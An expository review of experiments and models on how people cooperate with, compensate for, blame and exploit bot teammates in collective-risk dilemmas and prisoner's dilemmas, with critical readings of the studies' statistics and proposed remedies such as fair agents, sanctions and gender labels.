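If all six players give 2 units in every round, they reach the target exactly and each keeps 20. If nobody gives anything, each player has a one-in-ten chance of keeping 40 units, an average of 4. Players may still be tempted to free-ride, because if the other five give 24 units each, the sixth can give nothing and keep all 40.

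Suppose that a player has *w* units left and could bring the account up to the target by paying *x* of them. If she pays, she keeps *w* − *x* for certain. If she refuses and nobody else pays, she keeps *w* only if the group escapes the loss. With *p* as the chance of loss, she therefore earns more on average by paying when

*x* < *p* × *w*

If a player has 20 units left and a 90% chance of losing them, contributing up to 18 units is worthwhile to close a gap that nobody else will close. The limit falls to 10 units if the chance of loss is 50%.

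Even a selfish player can have a reason to give more when others give less. That reason weakens when the risk is low, and it disappears if the group can no longer reach the target, because further contributions then have no effect. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), a study of language-model agents in this kind of game, notes that human groups mostly reach the target when the risk is high.

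### Covering for bots that give too little

Suppose three humans play this game with three bots, each of which gives 2 units in odd-numbered rounds and nothing in even-numbered ones. Each bot gives 10 units in total, half of an equal share, so the humans have to give the other 90 of the 120 units.

| What the three humans give over the game | Final account | What each human keeps on average |
|---|---|---|
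| Nothing | 30 | 4 |
| 20 each (an equal share) | 90 | 2 |
| 30 each (covering the gap) | 120 | 10 |
| 20 from one, 70 from the other two together | 120 | 20 for the one, 5 for the others |

The humans as a group do worst when each gives only an equal share, because they pay and the group still fails. If they all cover the gap, each is left with 10 units, but each would prefer the others to cover it. In the last row, one human exploits the other two, who still earn more by paying than by letting the group fail.

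The humans also have to act early. If they give 2 units each for the first five rounds, the account holds 48 units, and the bots will add another 12. The three people can supply the other 60 only by giving the maximum in every remaining round. If they wait one more round to see whether the bots improve, they can no longer reach the target.

In this example, each bot ends with 30 units, three times as much as a human who helped to cover the gap. Some people may refuse to pay for such an unequal result. Von Schenk and colleagues' findings suggest that it should matter who receives the bots' earnings. If nobody receives them, humans who cover the gap aren't losing out to anyone, but if the bots' owners do, the humans are making those owners richer.

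The chance of loss also matters, because with these bots covering the gap beats giving nothing only if that chance is above 75%. At 50%, the humans would keep 20 units on average by giving nothing and only 10 by covering the gap. An experiment with a lower risk could find that people withdraw simply because they keep more that way.

### Human groups, delegates and mixed groups

Fernández Domingos and colleagues ran the game in Brussels, mostly with university students. In some groups, each participant chose one of five agents to play for her. In others, each participant set up her own agent by deciding how it would respond to the other members. Other groups combined three humans with three agents. For comparison, the researchers used human groups from *Timing uncertainty in collective risk dilemmas encourages group reciprocation and polarization* (2020).

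| Who made the contributions | Groups | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| Six humans | 12 | 66.7% |
| Six agents chosen from a list | 15 | 87% |
| Six agents set up by participants | 8 | 87.5% |
| Three humans and three agents | 16 | 68.8% |

The researchers conclude that delegation helps groups succeed. However, 20 of 23 groups of delegates succeeded, compared with 8 of 12 human groups, and chance could easily produce a gap of this size.

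For the mixed groups, the researchers used agents that had belonged to successful groups of delegates, hoping that they would encourage people to contribute. The mixed groups did about as well as human groups. Participants knew that their group included agents that people had designed to act on their behalf, but they weren't told which members were agents, and most could not work it out. Most could therefore respond to what each member gave, but not to whether that member was a bot.

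The agents participants designed show how people plan for a shortfall. Each designer chose a threshold and set how much the agent would give when the other five members' total in the last round was above, at or below it. Of the 48 designers, 41% made an agent that compensated, giving more when the others had given less, and about 10% made one that reciprocated. Another 31% made an agent that always gave 2 units, and 8% made one that never gave anything.

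Compensation was about four times as common as reciprocity in these plans, whereas half of Fischbacher and colleagues' participants in the standard public goods game were conditional cooperators. The two experiments differ in other ways, but their payoffs would lead one to expect this contrast. The designers were not necessarily especially generous, since an agent that gives more when others give less also gives less when they give more. Fernández Domingos and colleagues regard most compensation as selfish, because compensators wait to see how little they need to give.

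In both human and mixed groups, people mostly opened with 2 units. Between the fourth and sixth rounds, giving nothing became more common in groups that went on to fail and slightly less common in successful groups. People may have stopped giving because their group was already behind, or their group may have failed because they stopped giving. The comparison cannot show which happened, because the researchers sorted the groups by their final result.

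After the second round, people in successful mixed groups gave the maximum more often than people in successful human groups, but they also more often gave nothing. Some people seem to have contributed more and others less. Individual earnings also varied more in the mixed groups. Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2024), in *The art of compensation*, add that people earned more on average in the mixed groups, and take this as a hint that they let cooperative agents do some of the work. The agents gave about 8% more than the humans in the successful groups. A target thus gives people a reason to contribute more when their teammates contribute little, and less when their teammates contribute a lot.

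### Who people thought had given more

After the game, the researchers asked people in the mixed groups whether the humans or the agents had contributed more. In the five failed groups, 12 of the 15 people (80%) said the humans had, although the agents had given 0.33% more. In the 11 successful groups, 16 of the 33 people (48%) said the humans had.

An earlier version of the paper, *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas* (Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2021), describes this as a bias that "attaches guilt of failure to the artificial agents". The later version also concludes that people wrongly believe agents will contribute less. But participants answered the question after the game, so they were judging what had happened, not making a prediction, and they were not asked about blame. In the failed groups, humans and agents had given almost the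 same amount, so people who picked the humans were only slightly wrong.

The difference between failed and successful groups is also uncertain. It would narrowly miss the usual threshold for statistical significance even if all 48 people had answered independently, and the answers of people who had just played in the same group were not independent. Another possible explanation is that each participant was one of the humans, and people often overestimate their own share of joint work. They may be especially keen to believe that they did enough after a failure. If the researchers had told some participants that their group combined two groups of humans, such as students from two universities, those participants might have shown the same bias against the group they did not belong to.

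People gave their answers after their last decision, so the experiment cannot show whether those who suspected the agents would have treated them differently in another game.

### A model of players who offset the bots

Terrucha and colleagues explored compensation further with a mathematical model, without human participants. Each player in a group of six starts with one unit and can contribute a tenth of it. If fewer than three contribute, everyone loses everything with probability *r*.

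Some players are adaptive and tend to copy others who have earned more. The rest have fixed behaviour and represent bots. The fixed players in a group all contribute together with probability *p*, and otherwise none contributes.

Take a group with three adaptive players and three bots, and suppose that two of the adaptive players contribute. If the bots contribute as well, the group has enough contributors without the third adaptive player. If the bots do not, her contribution decides the result. On average it gains her

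*r* × (1 − *p*)

and costs her 0.1. With a 90% risk and bots that contribute 20% of the time, the gain is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so she should contribute. If the bots contribute 95% of the time, the gain is only 0.045, and she should keep her money.

When the risk was high, the simulated adaptive players generally contributed if the bots were unreliable and largely stopped if the bots were reliable. Groups failed more often when the bots were moderately reliable, because the bots contributed too rarely to secure the target and the adaptive players no longer made up the difference. A fairly helpful bot can therefore leave a group worse off than an unhelpful one if it leads the others to stop contributing too soon.

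With four bots and two adaptive players, the adaptive players did not contribute at all. This follows from the assumption that the bots act together. Either all four contribute and meet the target without help, or none does and the two adaptive players cannot meet it, so an adaptive player's contribution never changes the result. If each bot decided independently, sometimes one or two would contribute, and the adaptive players' contributions could then determine whether the group met the target.

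Adding more cooperative bots can lead the adaptive players to give more rather than less. Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2022) included a target of five contributors out of six in an earlier version of the model, published under the same title. With that target, adding many cooperative bots made the adaptive players contribute more, because the bots made a difficult target achievable. A worker might likewise give up on a weekly quota when the robots are broken and start trying again once they run well.

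The model shows what players would learn to do if they cared only about payoffs. Its learning players do not know that the fixed players are machines, and they feel no envy, loyalty or anger, so a group containing three stubborn humans would produce the same results. Real people might refuse to cover for a bot they consider unfair, or might cover for one more readily because they do not expect fairness from it.

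### Playing again after a failure

The best evidence of what people do after their group fails comes from *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025). In this online experiment, 460 people played a collective-risk dilemma in 115 groups of four. Each player started with 40 units, and a group that missed the target of 80 had a 50% chance of losing everything. After seeing the result, the same group unexpectedly got to play again.

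In 44 of the groups, people made their own contributions in each round. In the other 71, each person programmed an agent to contribute for them and could reprogram it only between the two games, so nobody had an independent bot as a teammate. This time, delegation did not raise the success rate. In the first game, 37 of the 44 groups without agents reached the target (84%), compared with 42 of the 71 groups with agents (59%).

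Among the groups without agents, those that had failed in the first game gave less in the second than those that had succeeded, and were less likely to reach the target. The researchers suggest that people gave up on the public good after losing to free-riders. But the failed groups had already given less in the first game, which is why they failed, and the change in each person's contribution between games did not differ significantly between failed and successful groups. The failed groups may have carried on as before, but because there were only seven of them, the comparison could have missed a real drop unless it was large.

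People who had programmed agents responded differently. Those in failed groups raised their contributions much more than those in successful groups, and in the second game the two no longer differed significantly in how much they gave. People in failed groups seem to have been compensating, and Terrucha and colleagues suggest that people may see a poor result as a programming mistake rather than a betrayal. Someone who sets up an agent in advance may also decide more calmly than someone who has just watched a groupmate give nothing.

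A simpler explanation could account for part of the change. People who make their own choices can correct them during the game, but people with an agent have to wait until the game ends, so their corrections show up between games. Groups whose agents had given too much also had a reason to cut back. When agents could give only 0, 2 or 4 units, groups overshot the target in the first game, giving about 92 units on average, and gave about 80 in the second. Some groups also fail because of an unlucky mix of agents, and would probably do better next time even if nobody's attitude changed.

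With a 50% risk, players lose less by withdrawing than in the Brussels experiment. If everyone gives an equal share, each player keeps 20 units. If nobody gives anything, each player has an even chance of keeping 40, which is also worth 20 on average. A group that gives up after a failure loses nothing on average, so these results provide little evidence about groups that would lose a lot from another failure.

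### Opinions of robots after a loss

Failure has a clearer effect on what people think of their robot teammates. In *Exploring Prosociality in Human-Robot Teams*, Correia, Mascarenhas and colleagues (2019) had 70 employees of an energy company each play a game with two robots. The three players formed a band that released an album in each of five rounds. Before each of the last four albums, a player could improve either their instrument skill, which made the band more likely to succeed, or their marketing skill, which raised their own income from a successful album. If three albums failed, all the players lost all their income.

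One robot always improved its instrument skill and the other always improved its marketing skill. The researchers secretly fixed the dice so that every band's first four albums alternated between failure and success, starting with a failure. The last album succeeded for half the participants and failed for the other half, who therefore lost the game. Afterwards, participants rated the robots from 1 to 7 and chose one as a partner for a hypothetical future game.

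| | After winning | After losing |
|---|---|---|
| Competence of the prosocial robot | about 4.7 | 4.9 |
| Competence of the selfish robot | about 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Chose the prosocial robot as a future partner | 21 of 35 | 34 of 35 |

Participants rated the prosocial robot as warmer than the selfish robot after both winning and losing. They rated it as significantly more competent, and clearly preferred it as a partner, only after losing. The ratings after winning are calculated from the published averages.

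The evidence is strong on partner choice but weaker on competence. The difference in competence after winning narrowly missed statistical significance, and the test of whether losing widened it narrowly reached significance. Losing may have strengthened an opinion that people already held.

People who lost blamed the selfish robot's strategy most, at 5.4 out of 7, compared with 3.5 for chance, 3.3 for their own strategy and 2.7 for the prosocial robot's strategy. They had some reason to, since the selfish robot had never helped the band, but 62 of the 70 participants had also put their own income first at least once. After a win, people gave similar credit to all four causes. These results don't show that people are especially ready to blame machines, because participants had no human teammate to blame.

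Correia, Gomes and colleagues (2020), in *The Dark Side of Embodiment*, compared what appear to be the same 70 employees, who played with robots, with 41 people who played online with bodiless agents that communicated through speech bubbles. Of the online players, 40 chose the prosocial agent as a future partner, including at least 21 of the 22 who had won. When the researchers combined both samples, people rated the prosocial partner as more competent even after winning, though the gap was larger after losing. The lack of a clear preference among winners may therefore apply only to the robots, whose speech and gestures could have distracted people from how the robots played. However, the online players also came from a different population and learned the rules differently, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of a body.

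Santos, Mascarenhas and colleagues (2020), in *Picky losers and carefree winners prevail in collective risk dilemmas*, studied whether being selective about partners only after a loss could help cooperation survive. This strategy makes some sense when a group needs only a minimum number of contributors. A group that succeeded had enough of them, so a selfish member did not ruin the result, although they may do so next time.

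Participants made all their decisions before the album that separated winners from losers, so the experiment could not test whether the final loss changed anyone's contributions. The earlier rounds do offer a hint. Of the 33 people who put their own income first exactly twice, 24 helped the band, then themselves, then the band, then themselves. Because the album results were fixed, this means they helped the band after each failed album and themselves after each successful one.

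If these 33 people had chosen the order at random, only five or six would have followed this pattern. The pattern fits compensation, but people may also have alternated between the two skills to keep them balanced. The market became harder to satisfy in the fourth round, which gave people another reason to help the band then. Giving some bands the opposite sequence of results would separate these explanations.

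Correia, Chandra and colleagues used the same game in a later experiment, *Walk the Talk!*, but made every band lose because their earlier work had suggested that losing sharpens people's views of the robots. Because no band won, the experiment cannot add to the comparison of winners and losers.

### Failure and the machine label together

Very few experiments examine how labelling a teammate as a machine affects people's response to a failure, and they are small. *Are artificial team mates scapegoats in computer games* describes a study in which 16 people played a team game with teammates who were, or who they believed were, humans or AI programs. Believing that a teammate was human or AI changed how people assigned credit and blame, and made them misjudge the teammate's skill. The study was a qualitative one of opinions, and is too small to show how large or common the effect is.

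Gall and Stanton varied the kind of machine. In *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less*, 31 people played an air-traffic control game with an artificial teammate and divided the blame when the shared task failed. The main result, given in the title, suggests that a machine's appearance and rank both affect how much people trust and blame it. The study had no human teammate for comparison, so it cannot show whether people blame machines more than they blame each other. In StarHarvest, the competitive game described earlier, people compensated for their bot teammates and directed more of the conflict at humans when they knew which players were bots, but the researchers did not assign teams to win or lose.

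It is risky to infer behaviour from any of these opinions. In *Protecting artificial team mates more seems like less*, 32 people played a cooperative game twice, once with a supposed human and once with an AI teammate. They could protect the teammate by yelling at a common enemy to draw its fire. Most said they had protected the supposed human more, but the game's records showed that they had protected the AI more. Someone who blames a robot after a bad week on the packing line may likewise keep freeing it when it gets stuck.

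## What makes people exploit cooperative bots less

People cooperate more with a bot that passes as human, though this requires deceiving them. Von Schenk and colleagues found that people are also more generous to a bot whose earnings go to a person. To find what else helps, researchers have compared countries, given bots different characters, let players reward and punish one another, and assigned bots a gender. Some of these experiments recorded only how much people cooperated, so a rise in cooperation could reflect less exploitation or less distrust.

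### Japan and the United States

Karpus and colleagues repeated two of their American games in Japan for *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (2025). They recruited 600 people through Yahoo! Crowdsourcing in the summer of 2021 and compared them with 604 Americans from the original study. They translated the instructions into Japanese and offered similar stakes. As before, nobody received the AI agent's points. The table shows percentages, first for human partners and then for AI partners.

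| Game and choice | United States (human / AI) | Japan (human / AI) |
|---|---|---|
| Trust game, second player: cooperated | 75 / 34 | 66 / 56 |
| Trust game, second player: defected despite expecting cooperation | 20 / 65 | 29 / 40 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperated | 49 / 36 | 41 / 42 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: defected despite expecting cooperation | 29 / 46 | 27 / 30 |

Among second players in the trust game, the gap between human and AI partners was 41 points in the United States and 10 in Japan. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The countries differed in the same direction in the prisoner's dilemma, but that difference could be due to chance.

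Karpus and colleagues write that exploitation of cooperative agents is absent in Japan, which goes further than their data. The evidence that exploitation is weaker there is much better than the evidence that it is absent. Across the two games combined, 61% of Japanese participants cooperated with an AI agent they knew or expected would cooperate, and 69% did so with a human. That gap is not statistically significant, but the data are compatible with anything from slightly better treatment of the agent to a gap of about 20 points in the human's favor. The researchers calculated that the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one they observed.

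The COVID-19 pandemic began between the original American games and the Japanese ones, but it probably had little effect on the trust game results, because American second players still exploited the agent in the 2020 repeat.

The proposed mechanism is guilt. On a scale from 0 to 6, Americans who had exploited an AI agent rated their guilt at 0.7 on average, compared with 1.5 for those who had exploited a human. Japanese participants who had exploited an agent rated their guilt at 2.5, about the same as those who had exploited a human. They were also angrier and more disappointed than the Americans, but still happy with the result (5.1 out of 6, compared with 5.7 for the Americans).

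People often react less strongly to machines than to humans. *Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion* describes brain-imaging studies in which unfair offers from a machine produced less activity in a region linked to negative emotions than unfair offers from a human did. If this difference is smaller in Japan, people there would have less reason to treat machines worse than humans. But the researchers asked about feelings only after people had chosen, so they cannot tell whether expecting to feel guilty stopped anyone from exploiting their partner.

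It is also unclear why feelings would differ between the countries. Karpus and colleagues mention religious traditions in which objects can have souls, and a study in which Japanese people were more likely than Americans to believe that robots can feel emotions. But they also cite a review of 50 studies suggesting that people in Japan see robots less positively than people in several Western countries do. Japanese participants may also have worried more about their reputation, or imagined a human who would gain or lose from the agent's result. An experimenter could test this last idea by telling people in both countries that nobody receives the agent's points. If the idea is right, cooperation should fall more in Japan.

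### An agent that sometimes breaks its word

Designers can choose how an agent behaves. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) gave language-model agents three different characters in *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*. The journal version, *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, appeared in 2026.

The participants were 1,152 students at five Chinese universities. Each played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with a new partner every time, and the two players sent each other two messages before choosing. Each player earned 70 points if both cooperated and 40 if both defected. If only one defected, that player earned 80 and the other 10.

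The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and differed in only one part of their instructions. The researchers instructed the cooperative agent to maximise its partner's payoff as well as its own, and the selfish agent to maximise only its own. They instructed the fair agent to value fairness and its partner's payoff, but to put itself first. None of the instructions covered when to cooperate or whether to keep a promise. The researchers truthfully told half the participants whether their partners were humans or "intelligent machines", and told the other half that a partner could be either.

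These are the results for participants who knew what their partners were, with 144 people in each row:

| Partner | Participants' cooperation, compared with human partners | Rounds with an agreement to cooperate | Agreements broken by participants | Agreements broken by partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | – | 75.5% | 45.2% | 45.2% |
| Fair agent | 3.8 points lower | 87.5% | 56.8% | 9.6% |
| Cooperative agent | 16.9 points lower | 81.1% | 68.2% | 0% |
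| Selfish agent | 26.5 points lower | 79.7% | 79.2% | 71.7% |

People cooperated with fair agents about as much as with humans, although the data are also compatible with cooperation up to 13 points lower. They cooperated clearly less with the cooperative agents, which never broke a promise.

Participants took advantage of the cooperative agents even though they trusted them most, so distrust cannot explain the exploitation. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated the trustworthiness of the cooperative agents at 2.4, the fair agents at 1.5 and other humans at −0.6. They also considered the cooperative agents less intelligent than the fair ones, and people who thought an agent was intelligent tended to cooperate with it more.

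Wang and colleagues explain the result by strong reciprocity, which means being willing to cooperate even without personal benefit, but ready to stop when others don't cooperate. Most people behave somewhat like this, as does a fair agent. People may therefore feel that the usual rules between humans apply to a fair agent but not to one that always gives. Participants' beliefs about one another fit this account. They guessed that others had cooperated most often with fair agents. They were divided about cooperative agents, with some expecting others to return the agent's cooperation and some expecting others to exploit it.

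Self-interest gives people no reason to treat the fair agent better. If an agent cooperates with probability *q*, a participant who defects instead of cooperating gains on average

10*q* + 30(1 − *q*)

The gain from defecting is 10 points against an agent that always cooperates and 12 against one that cooperates 90% of the time, so occasional betrayal makes defection slightly more profitable. Each partner was also new, so defecting could not hurt participants later. In the experiment by Anwar and Georgalos, it could, because participants kept the same partner for several rounds and GPT-5.2 retaliated. If broken promises reduced exploitation in the experiment with new partners, they must have done so by changing people's attitudes.

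### Do the broken promises explain the difference?

The direct evidence for this explanation is a curve relating each participant's cooperation to how often agents broke promises to them. Cooperation rises at first, peaks when agents break about 18% of their promises (calculated from the published coefficients), and then falls. But the researchers combined all three characters in one curve. The cooperative agents broke no promises and most of the fair agents broke few, so the initial rise may only reflect the finding that people cooperated more with fair agents than with cooperative ones. The characters could also differ in what they wrote. The researchers acknowledge in the journal version that the findings are correlational.

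Another problem is that, among participants who knew what their partners were, everyone who played with fair agents was in Xi'an and everyone else was in Kunming. Comparing fair with cooperative agents therefore also means comparing students in two cities. This does not affect the finding that people cooperated less with cooperative agents than with humans, since both groups were in Kunming.

When participants did not know what their partners were, they also cooperated with fair agents only 4 points more than with cooperative ones, a gap that chance could explain. The gap was 13 points when the agents were labeled as machines. The agents kept their promises about as often in both settings, so any benefit from broken promises may depend on the label. But participants who did not know tended to guess correctly that their partners were machines, which makes the weaker effect harder to explain.

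A better test would keep the messages the same and vary only whether the agent keeps its promises. Some agents could defect at random in 10% of rounds, and others only when a participant's messages gave them reason for doubt. Strong reciprocity predicts that defecting for a reason encourages more cooperation than defecting at random. In the existing study, experts read the fair agents' reasoning and attributed most of their defections to fear of being cheated or dislike of unequal outcomes, but participants never saw that reasoning.

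Participants still broke more agreements with the fair agents than with human partners, even though the agents kept about 90% of their agreements and the humans kept only 55%. Total cooperation was similar partly because the fair agents reached more agreements. If the agents had been as unreliable as the human partners, participants might still have cooperated less with them than with the humans.

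### Rewards and punishments

Players who stay together can penalize free-riding. In *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*, Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025) had 1,988 people in the United States play 20 rounds of a public goods game in groups of four. Each player received 20 tokens per round, and the experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.6. Every player was human, but the researchers told some participants that their three partners were machines.

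In the baseline version, players saw only the group's total. In the other four, they saw what each member had contributed. Three of those four also let players pay 4 tokens after every round to respond to each member. In one, they could give that member 12 tokens, in another they could take 12 away, and in the third they could do either.

| What players could see and do | Fewer tokens contributed with supposed machines (95% confidence interval) |
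|---|---|
| See the group's total | 2.4 to 4.0 |
| See each member's contribution | 1.5 to 5.8 |
| See contributions and reward | 2.2 to 5.9 |
| See contributions and punish | 1.0 to 4.2 |
| See contributions and either reward or punish | −1.5 to 2.3 |

Rewards alone and punishments alone each raised contributions, whether people thought their partners were humans or machines, but people still gave less when they thought their partners were machines. When rewards and punishments were both available, the researchers found no detectable gap.

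The gap shrank partly because people who knew their partners were human contributed less. With both tools instead of one, their contributions fell by 1.0 tokens, while contributions from people with supposed machines rose by 1.8. The fall could be due to chance, but if it is real, it accounts for about a third of the improvement. By a rough calculation, the gap with both tools is clearly smaller than the average gap with one, but not clearly smaller than the gap with punishment alone.

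A player gains 12 tokens by keeping all 20 instead of contributing them, the same amount that one reward adds or one punishment takes away. Players punished others in only 2% to 4% of possible cases, so the threat of punishment probably mattered more than the punishments themselves. They gave rewards much more often, though less often to supposed machines. When they could give rewards but not punish, they rewarded known humans in 73% of possible cases and supposed machines in 47%.

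Makovi and colleagues suggest that the threat of punishment stopped people from testing how little they could give. When only rewards were available, people who had just received two or three rewards from supposed machines tended to cut their next contribution, as if to see whether the rewards would continue. People with known human partners kept their contributions steady. When punishment was also possible, people with supposed machines did not make these cuts. The researchers noticed this pattern only after looking at the data and present it as exploratory. They also ran the versions of the experiment on different days, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

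The deception also makes the gap harder to interpret, because each member of a "machine" group was a person who thought the others were machines. If each gave a little less for that reason, the others would see low contributions and could cut back further. A real bot that kept contributing might prevent this decline, or people might exploit it more. The researchers did not ask what participants expected, so the lower contributions may reflect distrust as well as exploitation.

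Sanctions may also be unnecessary in many mixed groups. In the baseline groups, people who were told that only one or two of the other members were machines contributed as much as people who knew their group was all human. This fits Mutzner and colleagues' finding for groups of three people and one bot.

### Giving a bot a gender

Designers often try to make machines more likeable by giving them human features. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* notes that emotional expressions and humanlike faces have had little effect on cooperation. In *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2025) tested gender labels with 402 people in Britain. Each participant played a series of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas and predicted each partner's choice. The labels described partners as humans or AI bots, and as male, female, non-binary or not identifying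 with a gender. In fact, a program made every partner's choice at random.

People cooperated in 50.7% of rounds with supposed humans and 47.8% with supposed AI bots, a difference that is not statistically significant. They exploited AI partners more often, in about 21% of all rounds compared with 15% for human partners. This was largely offset by fewer defections in self-protection, as people defected while expecting their partner to defect in 31% of rounds with AI and 35% with humans.

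The gender label mattered more than whether the partner was human or AI:

| Partner's gender label | Cooperation with a human | Cooperation with an AI bot |
|---|---|---|
| Female | 62.2% | 55.0% |
| Male | 39.1% | 40.3% |
| Non-binary | 52.5% | 47.5% |
| Does not identify with a gender | 49.0% | 48.5% |

Participants' predictions about their partners suggest that calling a bot female does not protect it from exploitation. With human and AI partners combined, participants expected cooperation from 73% of partners labelled female and 40% of those labelled male. Among those who expected cooperation, 28% defected in both cases. The female label made people more trusting, but no less willing to exploit a partner they trusted. Because of this greater trust, participants exploited partners labelled female more often overall, in about 20% of rounds compared with 11% for those labelled male.

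In Bazazi and colleagues' detailed results, distrust was most common toward partners labelled as human men, although they summarise the results as showing that people distrusted male-labelled AI more than men. They also suggest that gender cues may have made the bots seem more human and so narrowed the overall gap between AI and human partners. Testing this would require comparing bots with and without such cues, but their analysis included only partners with a gender description. The gap almost disappeared for partners described as not identifying with a gender, but that description also makes a program sound like a person.

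### Who gains from the remedy

Some of these remedies protect the bot at people's expense. The fair agent, for example, received more cooperation than the cooperative agent but was also less generous. The rates at which participants and agents broke their agreements give a rough idea of who gained. If the two sides broke agreements independently of each other, these would be the average earnings in a round after an agreement:

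| Agent | Participant earns | Agent earns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 77 | 29 | 106 |
| Fair | 71 | 38 | 109 |

Participants earn about 6 points less with the fair agent than with the cooperative one, while the agent earns about 9 more. If a person receives the agent's earnings, the fair agent divides the money more equally and slightly increases the total. If nobody receives them, the fair agent only reduces what people earn. Two humans who broke their agreements at the observed rate would earn about 52 points each, so participants did better with either agent than they would have with another human.

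A business may reasonably want to stop customers from taking everything its agent offers, but a public service that exists to help people may have no reason to make its agent less generous, even if users give nothing back. On the packing line, a robot that occasionally refused to bring parts might earn more respect from the worker, but it would also slow down everyone else. A bot that accepts any treatment can still do harm if people carry their habits over to human partners. In Harrell and Traeger's experiments, however, people cooperated more with the next human after a cooperative first partner than after one that chose at random.

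In the experiment by Makovi and colleagues, the version that closed the gap did not leave people with the most money. Participants earned an average bonus of $4.21 when they could only reward one another, $3.83 when they could also punish, and $3.05 when they could only punish. These averages include both labels, and they partly reflect how often people gave rewards, because each reward created 8 extra tokens. Using the version that closed the gap with real machines would also mean letting machines fine people, which people might resent more than they did in the game.

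Giving bots humanlike features may be dishonest. A company could label a bot female to get cooperation that people would otherwise withhold, even though they can't learn from the label who benefits or how the bot will behave. Bazazi and colleagues also warn that exploiting bots labelled female could reinforce the way people treat women.

Truthfully telling people who receives a bot's earnings avoids most of these problems. The bot can stay generous without pretending to be human, and people can decide whether they care about the person who gains. This may not be enough on its own, since Americans still exploited an AI agent whose earnings went to an institution. None of these experiments combined a named beneficiary with sanctions or a fair character, so we don't know whether combining the remedies would reduce exploitation more than each does alone.
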